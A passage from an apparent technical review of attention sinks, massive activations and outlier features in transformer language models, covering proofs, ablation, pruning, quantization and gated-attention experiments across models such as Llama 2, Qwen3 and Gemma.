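On almost every input, a model that does the task almost perfectly must give almost all its attention to the first token at every position except the trigger.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a nearly perfect model keeps some fixed share of its attention, say 10 percent, on ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero. Their contribution to the output must be close to zero even though their weights are not, so their value vectors must be close to zero. The model must also output zero on shorter texts, where there is less to cancel with, and the proof uses this to show that each contribution must be small by itself and not just cancelled by the others.

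But the model uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it needs the content that the matrix has erased. Take two ordinary tokens, *z* and *z*′, that differ in one content entry and both have value vectors near zero. Put each of them in a three-token text between the first token and the trigger. The correct answers differ by half of *z* − *z*′, but the model's outputs can differ noticeably only along one fixed direction, which happens if the trigger gives itself more weight in one text than in the other. The proof picks a content entry that this difference cannot account for, so the model must get at least one answer wrong. The first token avoids this problem because it carries no content, so its value vector can be zero without any loss of information.

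Softmax is essential to the argument. Ran-Milo also considers ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and divides by the number of tokens after the first, without forcing the weights to sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\max(0, s_{ij})}{i-1}$$

Here the model can give every token after the first the same positive score when the trigger arrives, and give them all a score of zero at every other position. This solves the task perfectly with no attention to the first token. The proof that a sink is necessary still applies to other kinds of attention, as long as the weights always sum to at least some positive constant and adding a token never increases another token's weight. Small adjustments to softmax are therefore unlikely to remove the need for a sink in this task.

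Ran-Milo also trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens. Single-layer softmax models put nearly all their attention on the first token at positions other than the trigger, while ReLU models solved the task about as well without a sink. Models with two layers and two heads per layer showed the same difference.

However, the task punishes any output at the wrong moment, whereas a language model only needs a low average loss and can tolerate some noise. The theorem also covers only models made of attention alone, but a real model has feed-forward blocks and many heads per layer, which might cancel unwanted output. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. In a model with four layers of four heads, Ran-Milo found a head with almost no attention to the first token, although the model solved the task. The theorem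 therefore can't explain why nearly all the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink. It does suggest that a model may form a sink somewhere else if engineers penalize attention to the first token and keep softmax.

### Labels for groups of tokens

The no-op account best explains the sink at the first token, which is available in every text. It explains the sinks at later punctuation marks less well, because a head can already do nothing by attending to the first token. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that these later sinks label groups of tokens through a process called "catch, tag, release". Tokens are caught when they attend to a sink. The head then copies the sink's value vector into each of these tokens, giving them a common tag. The tagged tokens continue through the residual stream, where later layers can use the tag to find them.

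Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small task, which is to average the numbers that come after a separator. Each number *x* has the vector (*x*, −1), and the separator has the vector (0, −*s*), where *s* is large. Take *s* = 100 and the sequence 7, 3, separator, 2, 4. The correct answer is 3. The first layer changes the vectors as follows:

| Token | Before the first layer | After the first layer |
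|---|---|---|
| 7 | (7, −1) | (7, 0) |
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| Separator | (0, −100) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 99) |

In this layer, the attention score is the dot product of the two tokens' vectors. The token 4 has a score of 100 with the separator but only 29 with the token 7, so it attends almost entirely to the separator. The value matrix keeps only the second entry of the separator's vector and reverses its sign, which adds a tag of 100 to the second entry of each token that attends to the separator. The numbers before the separator can't attend to it, so they don't get the tag. In the second layer, the score is the product of the second entries. The last token has a score of 99 × 99 = 9,801 with both 2 and 4, and zero with everything else. It splits its attention equally between them and outputs their average, 3.

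The theorem shows only that a model with these particular weights solves the task as *s* goes to infinity. The paper describes this as a proof that averaging requires the mechanism, but the theorem does not rule out other solutions. A later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks* (2025), claims only that a model can solve a minimal problem this way and that the mechanism emerges when the model is trained to do so.

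The evidence from real models comes mainly from Phi-3 Medium, an open model from Microsoft. Zhang and colleagues found that two sinks in one layer 3 head attracted different groups of later tokens. The head's outputs clustered by which sink each token attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in the residual stream at layer 17. The tags evidently last, but this clustering alone doesn't show that later layers use them.

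To test whether the model depends on tagging, the researchers compared three ways of deleting half of its weights. OATS stores each weight matrix as the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one, which is built from only a few directions. In one head, the sinks vanished when the researchers deleted the low-rank part. The other two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, are not specifically designed to preserve low-rank structure, and they lost a sink that OATS kept in another head.

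All three compressed models did about equally well on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when the prompt contained no worked examples. With up to five examples, the OATS model did better than the other two, and the SparseGPT model did not improve. The theory predicts this result if tags help the model keep the examples apart. But the three compression methods change the whole model, so other damage could also explain why the SparseGPT model did not improve with examples.

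The later version reports that simple classifiers can extract information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. This shows that the tags contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Testing that would require an intervention, such as replacing one tag with another and checking whether the answer changes. The later version also finds that tagging involves more heads in reasoning models, and that sinks are just as common in recent models that normalize their queries and keys.

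A sink that tags tokens needs a substantial value vector, while one that serves as a no-op needs a value vector close to zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first token provides the constant or the no-op and later sinks provide the tags. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* gives this some support. It describes a classifier that takes only attention maps as input, yet relies mostly on sinks with large value vectors. If all sinks were no-ops, their value vectors should be small, and there would be little reason for this pattern.

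The two roles also have opposite effects on mixing. A sink with a value vector near zero keeps tokens distinct, while one with a large value vector makes all the tokens that attend to it more alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tagging may be a cause of rank collapse, an extreme form of over-mixing in which the tokens' vectors are confined to a few directions. Predicting what a sink does for the model therefore requires measuring its value vector as well as the attention it receives.

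### Help for heads that read nearby text

Shangwen Sun and colleagues observed that sink heads mostly attend to nearby tokens when they aren't attending to the sink. They suspected that sinks help these heads ignore distant text. To test this, they trained 7B models that differed in which positions counted toward the loss. If only positions from 1,024 on count, the loss never includes predictions made from a short context.

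| Positions counted in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Excluding short contexts from the loss reduced the sink ratio from 46 to 13 percent, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. Most of the standard model's sinks were evidently not needed for that performance. Massive activations grew tenfold at the same time, so sinks and massive activations can change in opposite directions.

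The models trained without short contexts had few sinks but predicted text just as well, so sinks may not explain why models with more of them predicted text better in many of the other experiments by Shangwen Sun and colleagues. When they increased the size of each head from 8 dimensions to 128, for example, the sink ratio rose from 4.1 to 46.0 percent and perplexity fell from 11.3 to 10.1. The larger heads could have improved the predictions without any help from the sinks.

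It is less clear that sinks exist to help with nearby text. The ratio between the weights of two tokens depends only on their own scores:

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = e^{\,s_{ij}-s_{ik}}$$

A sink doesn't appear in this formula, so it can't by itself make a head favor near tokens over distant ones. Suppose ten nearby tokens each have a score of 5 and 4,000 distant ones each have a score of 0. The distant tokens together get 73 percent of the weight, and the nearby ones get 27 percent. Adding a sink with a score of 9 reduces both shares by the same factor, to 29 and 11 percent. A sink can therefore reduce the contribution of all these tokens when the distant ones would otherwise dominate the head's output, which is close to the no-op account.

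The sink ratio also covers only the first 64 positions. A model whose loss starts at position 1,024 was not trained on its predictions there, so its heads may behave differently at those positions than they do later in a long text. Sink ratios from the positions that counted in training would make the experiment more convincing.

### Vital tokens and spare heads

Sok and colleagues removed the heads that rely most on sinks from models in the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. They ranked heads by how much attention each gave to the first token on MMLU questions, then set the chosen heads' part of the output matrix to zero. Removing these heads should do serious damage if sinks were essential wherever they appear.

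Removing a single head with a strong sink almost never changed a model's MMLU score. Removing a head with a weak sink had more varied effects and sometimes lowered the score noticeably. The heads that could be removed without affecting the score were concentrated in the deeper layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads in early layers also had strong sinks, and removing these occasionally reduced accuracy.

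Sok and colleagues then removed many heads at once. These are the results, in percent, for two models after they pruned the 12.5 percent with the strongest sinks:

| Test | Gemma 3 4B before | Gemma 3 4B after | Qwen3 4B before | Qwen3 4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight multiple-choice tests | 64.8 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 39.2 | 26.3 | 86.1 | 31.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 34.8 | 34.1 | 75.0 | 54.3 |

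Removing the heads barely changes scores on multiple-choice tests, but it does more harm on math problems, where the model has to write out a solution. Qwen3 4B lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy on these problems, while Gemma 3 12B's GSM8K score fell only from 71.5 to 66.7 percent. Two established pruning methods lowered GSM8K scores even more in all four models, so ranking heads by their sinks is still a good way to choose which ones to remove, although the math results suggest that not all of these heads are spare.

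One possible explanation is that small errors add up over the many steps of a written solution. Another, based on the no-op account, is that a head idle on multiple-choice questions may be active on other material, like the Llama 2 head that responds to code but not to encyclopedia text. Sok and colleagues measured attention on MMLU, so their ranking would mark such a head as safe to remove. Repeating the ranking on mathematical text would help distinguish between the two explanations.

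Whether a set of heads counts as redundant depends heavily on the measure, and perplexity and test accuracy can rank pruning methods differently. When Sok and colleagues pruned a quarter of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, its average on the multiple-choice tests fell from 67.3 to 63.1 percent, while perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Wanda-SP, a version of Wanda that removes whole components, raised perplexity only to 10.8 but lowered the test average to 57.2 percent.

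Yoo and colleagues found that a strong sink does not reliably indicate how important an individual head is in Qwen2.5-Omni. They removed heads one at a time and tested the model for audio-visual hallucinations. Removing a head in layer 15 with a sink score of 0.76 improved the overall result by 1.4 percent, while removing one in layer 24 with a score of 0.78 worsened it by 3.9 percent. These examples were selected from many heads, so some differences will arise by chance. Still, they show why it would be rash to delete every sink head without checking what else it does.

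Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B fails badly when it loses its first tokens. This is compatible with the evidence above because removing a sink token is very different from removing a sink head. In the three-token example, the head outputs (0.12, 0.04) when nothing in the text is relevant. Removing the head changes this to (0, 0), which barely affects later layers. If the sink token is removed instead, the head has to divide its attention between the other two tokens, and its output jumps to (1.5, 3), a change about 26 times larger. This happens in every head that was using the sink, so in a large model hundreds of heads can add irrelevant information at once.

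A sink token can therefore be vital even if most of the heads that attend to it are idle, partly because it keeps them idle. Sok and colleagues similarly distinguish an anchor token that matters to the whole model from heads that are individually expendable. So if pruning heads does little harm, that is not evidence against the no-op account. If anything, the account should lead us to expect it, at least on texts where the pruned heads are idle.

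How much a model depends on one particular token also varies with its type. Diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right, develop sinks too, but masking them reduces performance only slightly. A likely reason is that every token can attend to all the others, so when one sink is masked, another token can serve as a sink instead. In an ordinary language model, the first token is hard to replace because it is the only one that every other token can attend to.

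## What do massive activations and other outliers do for the model?

Massive activations appear to supply the model with a constant. Their values hardly change from text to text, and many models fail when researchers set them to zero, but the same models work well when given the constant in another way. Residual sinks, which are large for nearly every token, seem instead to control how strongly the rest of a token's vector reaches the next block. The evidence for this second role is weaker.

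### Zero or the average

Mingjie Sun and colleagues started the debate with an ablation. They changed the massive activations of two Llama 2 models only in the layer where these values first appear, then let the rest of the computation run as usual.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
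| Llama 2 7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to their averages | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm.

The averages work well because the values barely vary. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, about 6 percent of the mean. In Llama 2 13B, the figure was about 1 percent. Mingjie Sun and colleagues therefore compare massive activations to a bias, the constant *b* that a layer computing *Wx* + *b* adds whatever its input. They suggest that the first token is a good place to store such a constant because every text has a first token. Delimiters are suitable too, since they carry little meaning that the constant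 could overwrite.

Normalization helps explain why setting a massive activation to zero does so much damage. In the earlier example, RMSNorm turned the vector (1000, 2, −1, 3) into (2.000, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006). Lowering the first entry by 6 percent, to 940, gives the same output to three decimal places. Setting it to zero gives (0, 1.07, −0.53, 1.60), which magnifies the other entries about 270 times.

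Zero ablation can have side effects like this anywhere in a model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components read from the same residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can push later components outside their normal range. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can give a lower loss than the optimal one. Any extra loss from using zero instead of the optimal constant is due to the choice of replacement, not the missing information.

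Mean ablation replaces a value of about 2,557 with exactly 2,557, so the massive activation stays in place. The experiment shows that the model does not rely on the variation in these values, but not that it could work without a large value. Together, zero and mean ablation show that Llama 2 relies on a constant, and that zero ablation overstates what the model would lose if something else supplied that constant.

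Not every model relies on this constant to the same degree. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
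| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

A model that guessed evenly among 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. Mistral 7B does far worse than that after the ablation, so it must be assigning almost no probability to the correct tokens, while Gemma 3 12B hardly changes. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail. The damage tended to be worse where massive activations appear abruptly and then stay level through the middle layers, but Gemma 7B failed without this pattern. We therefore can't conclude from Llama 2 results that massive activations are indispensable to language models in general.

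### Supplying the constant another way

The first token can influence later tokens only through its keys and values. If massive activations matter because they make these keys and values constant, it should be possible to delete the activations and insert the keys and values directly.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, did this with trained models. They ran each model on 64 short texts and stored the average key and value of the sink tokens in every layer after the massive activation normally appears. When the model processed a new text, they set the sink token's vector to zero inside the feed-forward block that would have created the massive activation. In the layers that followed, they made attention use the stored keys and values. Near the end of the model, where a block normally cancels the massive activation, they put back an average vector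 for the sink token.

The models worked almost as well as before. At full precision, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.48 in Llama 2 7B and from 3.32 to 3.33 in Llama 2 70B. Average accuracy on eight common-sense tests stayed at 62.44 percent in the 7B model and fell from 68.95 to 68.84 percent in the 70B model. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell a little more, from 66.89 to 65.84 percent. Quantization benefited greatly. With simple rounding to 4 bits, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 5,860, compared with 6.31 with Chen and colleagues' method. The stored vectors took up less than one megabyte.

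This experiment separates the constant from the large number that normally produces it, which mean ablation can't do. In these models, the middle layers can evidently work without massive activations as long as attention gets the right keys and values. The attention sink is still there, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of removing it. Perplexity and common-sense tests could also miss some effects, such as the resistance to adversarial changes that Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) link to massive activations in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*.

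Chen and colleagues also measured how attention uses the constant. The normalized vectors of the sink token and an ordinary token are nearly perpendicular, but the key matrix pushes them apart, so their keys have a cosine similarity of about −0.55. The queries of ordinary tokens have a similarity of about 0.50 with the sink's key, but about −0.20 with ordinary keys. The sink's vector also lies along directions that the value matrix shrinks almost to nothing, which explains why its value vector is so small.

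Queries also have to keep matching the sink's key over a long text. To encode position, these models rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, which could make the match drift. But two entries of the key supply about 75 percent of the sink's positive score, and they mostly belong to pairs that rotate slowly, around number 55 of 64. With Llama 2 7B's settings, such a pair turns by about 21 degrees over 1,000 tokens, while the fastest pair turns by 57 degrees at every token. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model actively protects the constant. Training could equally favor slow pairs because a sink whose score drifted would be unreliable, whatever the sink is for.

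A model can also learn the constant as an ordinary parameter. Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in which every head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. It performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and did not develop massive activations. This supports Shangwen Sun and colleagues' description of massive activations as implicit parameters, which training stores in a token because the standard design has no place for such a constant.

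Shi and colleagues argue that storing a constant this way makes attention less able to adapt to the input, because the first token has nearly the same direction in every text. Starting at the layer where massive activations appear, they masked some of the dimensions that have large normalization weights in the input to attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, this raised the scores on five benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points without further training. It weakened the attention sinks but did not remove them. The gains are small, but they suggest that training does not always give the constant the best strength for these tests.

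### How an outlier rescales the other values

A residual sink can't be a constant stored in one token, because it is large for almost all of them. Qiu and colleagues propose that it works through outlier-driven rescaling, the use of one very large value to shrink all the others during normalization. The full formula for RMSNorm includes a learned weight γ for each dimension *k*:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{\sqrt{d}\;h_k}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

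Consider a vector (*x*, 1, 1, 1), where the first dimension has a learned weight of 0.005 and the others have a weight of 1. Raising *x* has the following effect:

| *x* | Output in the first dimension | Output in each other dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

The first entry shrinks the others fiftyfold, but its own output never exceeds 0.01.

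The model can use the outlier to control the overall strength of the next block's input only because the outlier's learned RMSNorm weight is small. Without learned weights, the output of RMSNorm always has length √*d*, so a growing outlier would shrink the values in the other dimensions and enlarge its own, leaving the overall strength unchanged. A weight near zero removes the outlier's share, so the next block receives a weaker signal overall.

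Qiu and colleagues express this as a bound. Let *r* be the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, and let ε be the outlier's weight divided by the largest weight. The root mean square of the output, which measures its typical size, then satisfies

$$\text{RMS}(\text{output}) \le \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2 r^2}$$

The first term under the root is the maximum contribution from the ordinary dimensions, and the second is the outlier's contribution. With ε = 0.004, the root falls from 0.87 at *r* = 0.5 to 0.14 at *r* = 0.99, whereas with ε = 1 it stays at 1 however large the outlier becomes.

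Vectors in real models have thousands of dimensions, so an outlier must be very large to have much effect. If a vector has 2,048 entries and all but one are of size 1, the remaining entry must reach about 78 to halve the others' outputs and about 450 to cut them to a tenth.

The learned weights in trained models fit this account. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, dimension 304 was a residual sink. Most normalization weights were close to 1, but the weight for dimension 304 was far lower in every layer, with a minimum of 0.004. With 2,048 dimensions, no value can exceed about 45 after the division by length, and a weight of 0.004 reduces 45 to 0.18. The outlier thus helps set the scale for every other dimension while contributing little itself. Similarly, an attention sink receives most of the attention but has a small value vector.

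A small weight alone doesn't prove that the outlier is useful, because training could also mute an accidental outlier to keep it from disturbing the next block. A second experiment by Qiu and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. They added a learned multiplier for each dimension just before RMSNorm. In dimension 1326, training raised the multiplier to 7.19 and lowered the weight after normalization to 0.06, so the model learned to enlarge the dimension and then suppress it within a single step. We would expect this if large values serve to change the length by which RMSNorm divides, but not if they are only a nuisance.

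When Qiu and colleagues instead added a learned gate after RMSNorm, residual sinks shrank and the weight furthest from 1 was 0.73. A gate that multiplied the whole vector by one number reduced the sinks about as much as a gate with a separate number for each dimension. This also fits the rescaling explanation, because an outlier can only scale the other dimensions by a common factor. Training with the outliers capped but no gate gave worse results. They acknowledge that they haven't explained why a model needs rescaling.

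The bias account and the rescaling account are compatible. A massive activation is an extreme case of rescaling, where one or two entries are so large that normalization shrinks the rest of the token's vector almost to zero. This leaves the constant that the bias account describes.

### Features that are nearly always on

Some of the clearest evidence that a trained model uses rescaling comes from research on sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to break a token's vector into a sum of learned features, called latents. Only a few latents should be active at once, but some are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. These dense latents are hard to interpret, and researchers suspected that they were artifacts of how the autoencoder is trained.

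In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training method creates dense latents, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions covered by an autoencoder's dense latents from the model's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If the training method created dense latents, they should have come back, but the new autoencoder had far fewer of them. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense ones remained.

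The autoencoder does affect how these features look. Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, because a latent can't be negative and the autoencoder uses two of them to cover one line that already exists in the model.

Retraining can show that the directions exist, but not that the model uses them. The most useful evidence of use comes from latents whose directions have almost no direct effect on next-token scores. These were rare among all latents in layer 25 but made up 40 percent of the dense ones. One had an unusually large effect on the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Entropy fell when Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues ablated that latent's direction, but the effect was much smaller when they kept the RMSNorm scaling factor fixed.

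Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 percent. If a large value in a direction that doesn't itself affect these scores makes RMSNorm halve everything else, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 percent. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident. Removing such a direction could therefore change how certain a model is without changing its top answer, so a test that only counts correct answers might not detect the change.

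Some other dense latents track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which is useful at every position. In the last layers, some raise the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Some pairs in the middle layers seem to follow the current topic, and their meaning changes from text to text. Pushing the model's vector toward one side of such a pair shifted its output toward the topic that side had marked earlier in the same passage. A language model then judged which side the output matched. It could not match the output to either side in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the researchers described the side using examples from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts.

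Dense latents differ from outliers because a direction can be active on many tokens without having especially large activations. Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues also explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and some could be mixtures of rarer features. Still, their results are a reason to be careful with penalties that force an autoencoder to avoid dense latents, since these could make its account of the model look simpler by leaving out something the model uses.

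### Compression in the middle layers

Massive activations also affect measurements of a model's representations. In many models, a measure of the variety among token vectors drops sharply in the middle layers and recovers near the end. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces this drop, called a compression valley, to the massive activation at the first token.

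The measure treats all the token vectors in a text as the rows of a matrix *X*. The squared singular values of the matrix, σ₁², σ₂² and so on, give the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by the total gives shares *p*, and their entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

If the vectors spread evenly over many directions, the entropy is high. If nearly everything lies along one direction, it is close to zero.

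The argument that a massive activation lowers the entropy takes only a few steps. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's vector and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value is the most that any single direction can capture. The first token's own direction captures all of *M*, plus the fraction α of *R* that happens to lie along it. Therefore

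$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

Suppose the first token's vector has a length of 1,000 and 100 other tokens have vectors of length 10, all perpendicular to the first. Then *M* is 1,000,000, *R* is 10,000 and α is zero, so one direction holds at least 99 percent of the total squared length. The entropy is at most about 2 percent of its maximum. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, bounds of this kind nearly matched the measured values.

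An ablation supports the causal claim. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token, which prevented the massive activation. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 on their scale instead of dropping to 0.02, and the share of sink heads, normally 85 to 100 percent in the affected layers, fell to zero. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several layers, and the researchers had to ablate all of them to remove the compression entirely. They report that sinks sometimes persisted after the compression was gone.

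"Compression" is a misleading word for part of this effect. In the example with 101 tokens, the entropy would be close to zero even if the 100 ordinary vectors were all perpendicular to one another. Adding one much longer vector to the matrix lowers the entropy without changing the other vectors. RMSNorm also treats each token separately, so the first token's length doesn't shrink the others. To test whether ordinary tokens lose variety in the middle layers, researchers would have to leave the first token out of the calculation.

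Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues base a broader theory on the valley. They propose that a model works in three stages. In roughly the first 20 percent of layers, attention is spread widely and tokens exchange information. Massive activations then appear, sinks limit further mixing, and the model processes the information it has gathered. In the last 15 percent of layers, the vectors of ordinary tokens grow until the first token's vector is less than ten times as long as theirs, and many heads attend to the current token or the one before it.

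The theory is consistent with how classification and next-token prediction differ across layers. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the vectors from each layer, accuracy usually peaked between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the model, while next-token predictions kept improving up to the last layer. But middle layers differ from early and late ones in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that massive activations cause the peak. A more direct test would be to train the same classifiers on vectors from the ablated Llama 3 8B and see whether the peak disappears.

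Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-OSS, whose heads have learned sinks, has massive activations. Qiu and colleagues found none, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report them at the first token, along with compression and some remaining attention sinks. The results may differ because Qiu and colleagues averaged the activations over all layers, which would make a peak in only some layers less visible. If the massive activations are real, the bias account could explain them, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also suggest. The learned sink absorbs attention but has no value vector, so a head can use it to do nothing, but not to add a constant. The model might still need the first token for that.

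## Can a model be trained without them at no cost?

Several teams have trained language models that have few attention sinks, or far smaller massive activations, and that predict text as well as standard models. Most of these models contain a gate or an extra normalization layer that could serve the same function as the sinks or massive activations. Suppressing these patterns without providing a substitute has produced conflicting results. Clipping large values raised the loss of one model or stopped it from training at all, while penalizing them lowered the perplexity of others.

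### Clipping with and without a gate

Qiu and colleagues tested suppression and replacement in the same model. They trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter transformer on 120 billion tokens each and kept the number of parameters constant. In some versions they clipped the residual stream, which resets any value beyond a limit to the limit itself. In others they added gated attention, sometimes together with GatedNorm, their name for the gate after RMSNorm that shrinks residual sinks. If *y* is the output of RMSNorm, GatedNorm changes it to

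$$y' = y \odot \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)$$

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which always lies between 0 and 1. The first matrix squeezes the 2,048 entries of *y* into about 16 and the second expands them again, so the gates add only 3.7 million parameters in total.

These are the final losses. A dash marks a combination without a reported result.

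| Change | Standard attention | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| Clip at 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| Clip at 100 | Diverged | – |
| Clip at 10 | Diverged | 1.960 |
| Sigmoid in the feed-forward block | 1.975 | 1.955 |
| Learned multiplier before RMSNorm | – | 1.954 |
| GatedNorm | – | 1.951 |

With standard attention, a limit of 10 or 100 made training diverge, with the loss growing out of control. A limit of 1,000 caused frequent spikes in the loss and left it 0.006 higher, about 0.6 percent in perplexity. With gated attention, even a limit of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. The gate evidently performs most of the function that clipping disrupts in standard attention.

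The row for the feed-forward block supports this. That block normally uses SiLU, whose output can grow without limit. Replacing it with a sigmoid, which can't exceed 1, cut the largest activation in the standard model from about 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. The same swap did not raise the gated model's loss. A sigmoid limits activations much more gently than clipping does, so the pattern doesn't depend on an abrupt limit.

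The smallest differences in the table are less reliable. Clipping raises a gated model's loss by 0.003, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that residual sinks contribute to performance, but two training runs can easily differ by that much by chance. GatedNorm's lower loss also doesn't show that residual sinks were holding the model back. The version with one number for the whole vector shrank the sinks about as much, yet its loss was close to that of the model without GatedNorm. The improvement must come largely from the finer control of having a separate number for each dimension.

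Qiu and colleagues also tried GatedNorm in two larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Both already had gated attention, and three quarters of their layers used linear attention. In the 7B model, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, GatedNorm raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 41.7 to 43.1. In the 24B model, trained on 500 billion tokens, the average rose from 52.7 to 54.8. That 2.1-point gain shrinks to 1.4 points without one mathematics benchmark, on which the score rose from 53.9 to 62.7.

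Storing the 24B model's weights and activations in 4 bits slightly increased GatedNorm's advantage. The average score fell by 1.8 points without GatedNorm and by 1.4 points with it. The difference was much larger on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in many languages, where the score fell from 59.3 to 51.9 without GatedNorm and from 59.7 to 56.8 with it.

The learned multiplier before RMSNorm did worst when quantized to 4 bits, losing about 3 points on average and 8.9 on MGSM. It smooths the residual stream by moving the outlier into a parameter, which recreates the large value inside the normalization step. A smaller peak in the residual stream therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will quantize well.

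### Why a fixed gate can't replace a sink

Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared a wider range of substitutes in their 7B models. The perplexities are nearly the same throughout, but the effects on sinks and massive activations differ sharply:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
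| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Input-dependent gate for each dimension | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One input-dependent gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Gate that depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Gate that depends only on the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

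Sandwich normalization adds an RMSNorm step to the output of each block, so that no block can add a huge value to the residual stream. In the QKNorm version, the normalization before attention applies only to the queries and keys. This change nearly eliminated massive activations, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that their main role is to influence queries and keys. Almost all the sinks remained in both versions.

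Only gates removed the sinks, and only when the gate depended on the token's current vector and each head had its own. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the first token is the sink and its value vector is zero. The head's output for token *i* is then

$$o_i = (1-a_{i1})\sum_{j=2}^{i}\tilde{a}_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \tilde{a}_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{i1}}$$

The adjusted weights sum to one, so the weighted sum of the value vectors is exactly what the head would output without the sink. Like a gate, the sink multiplies this output by a factor between 0 and 1 that changes from token to token.

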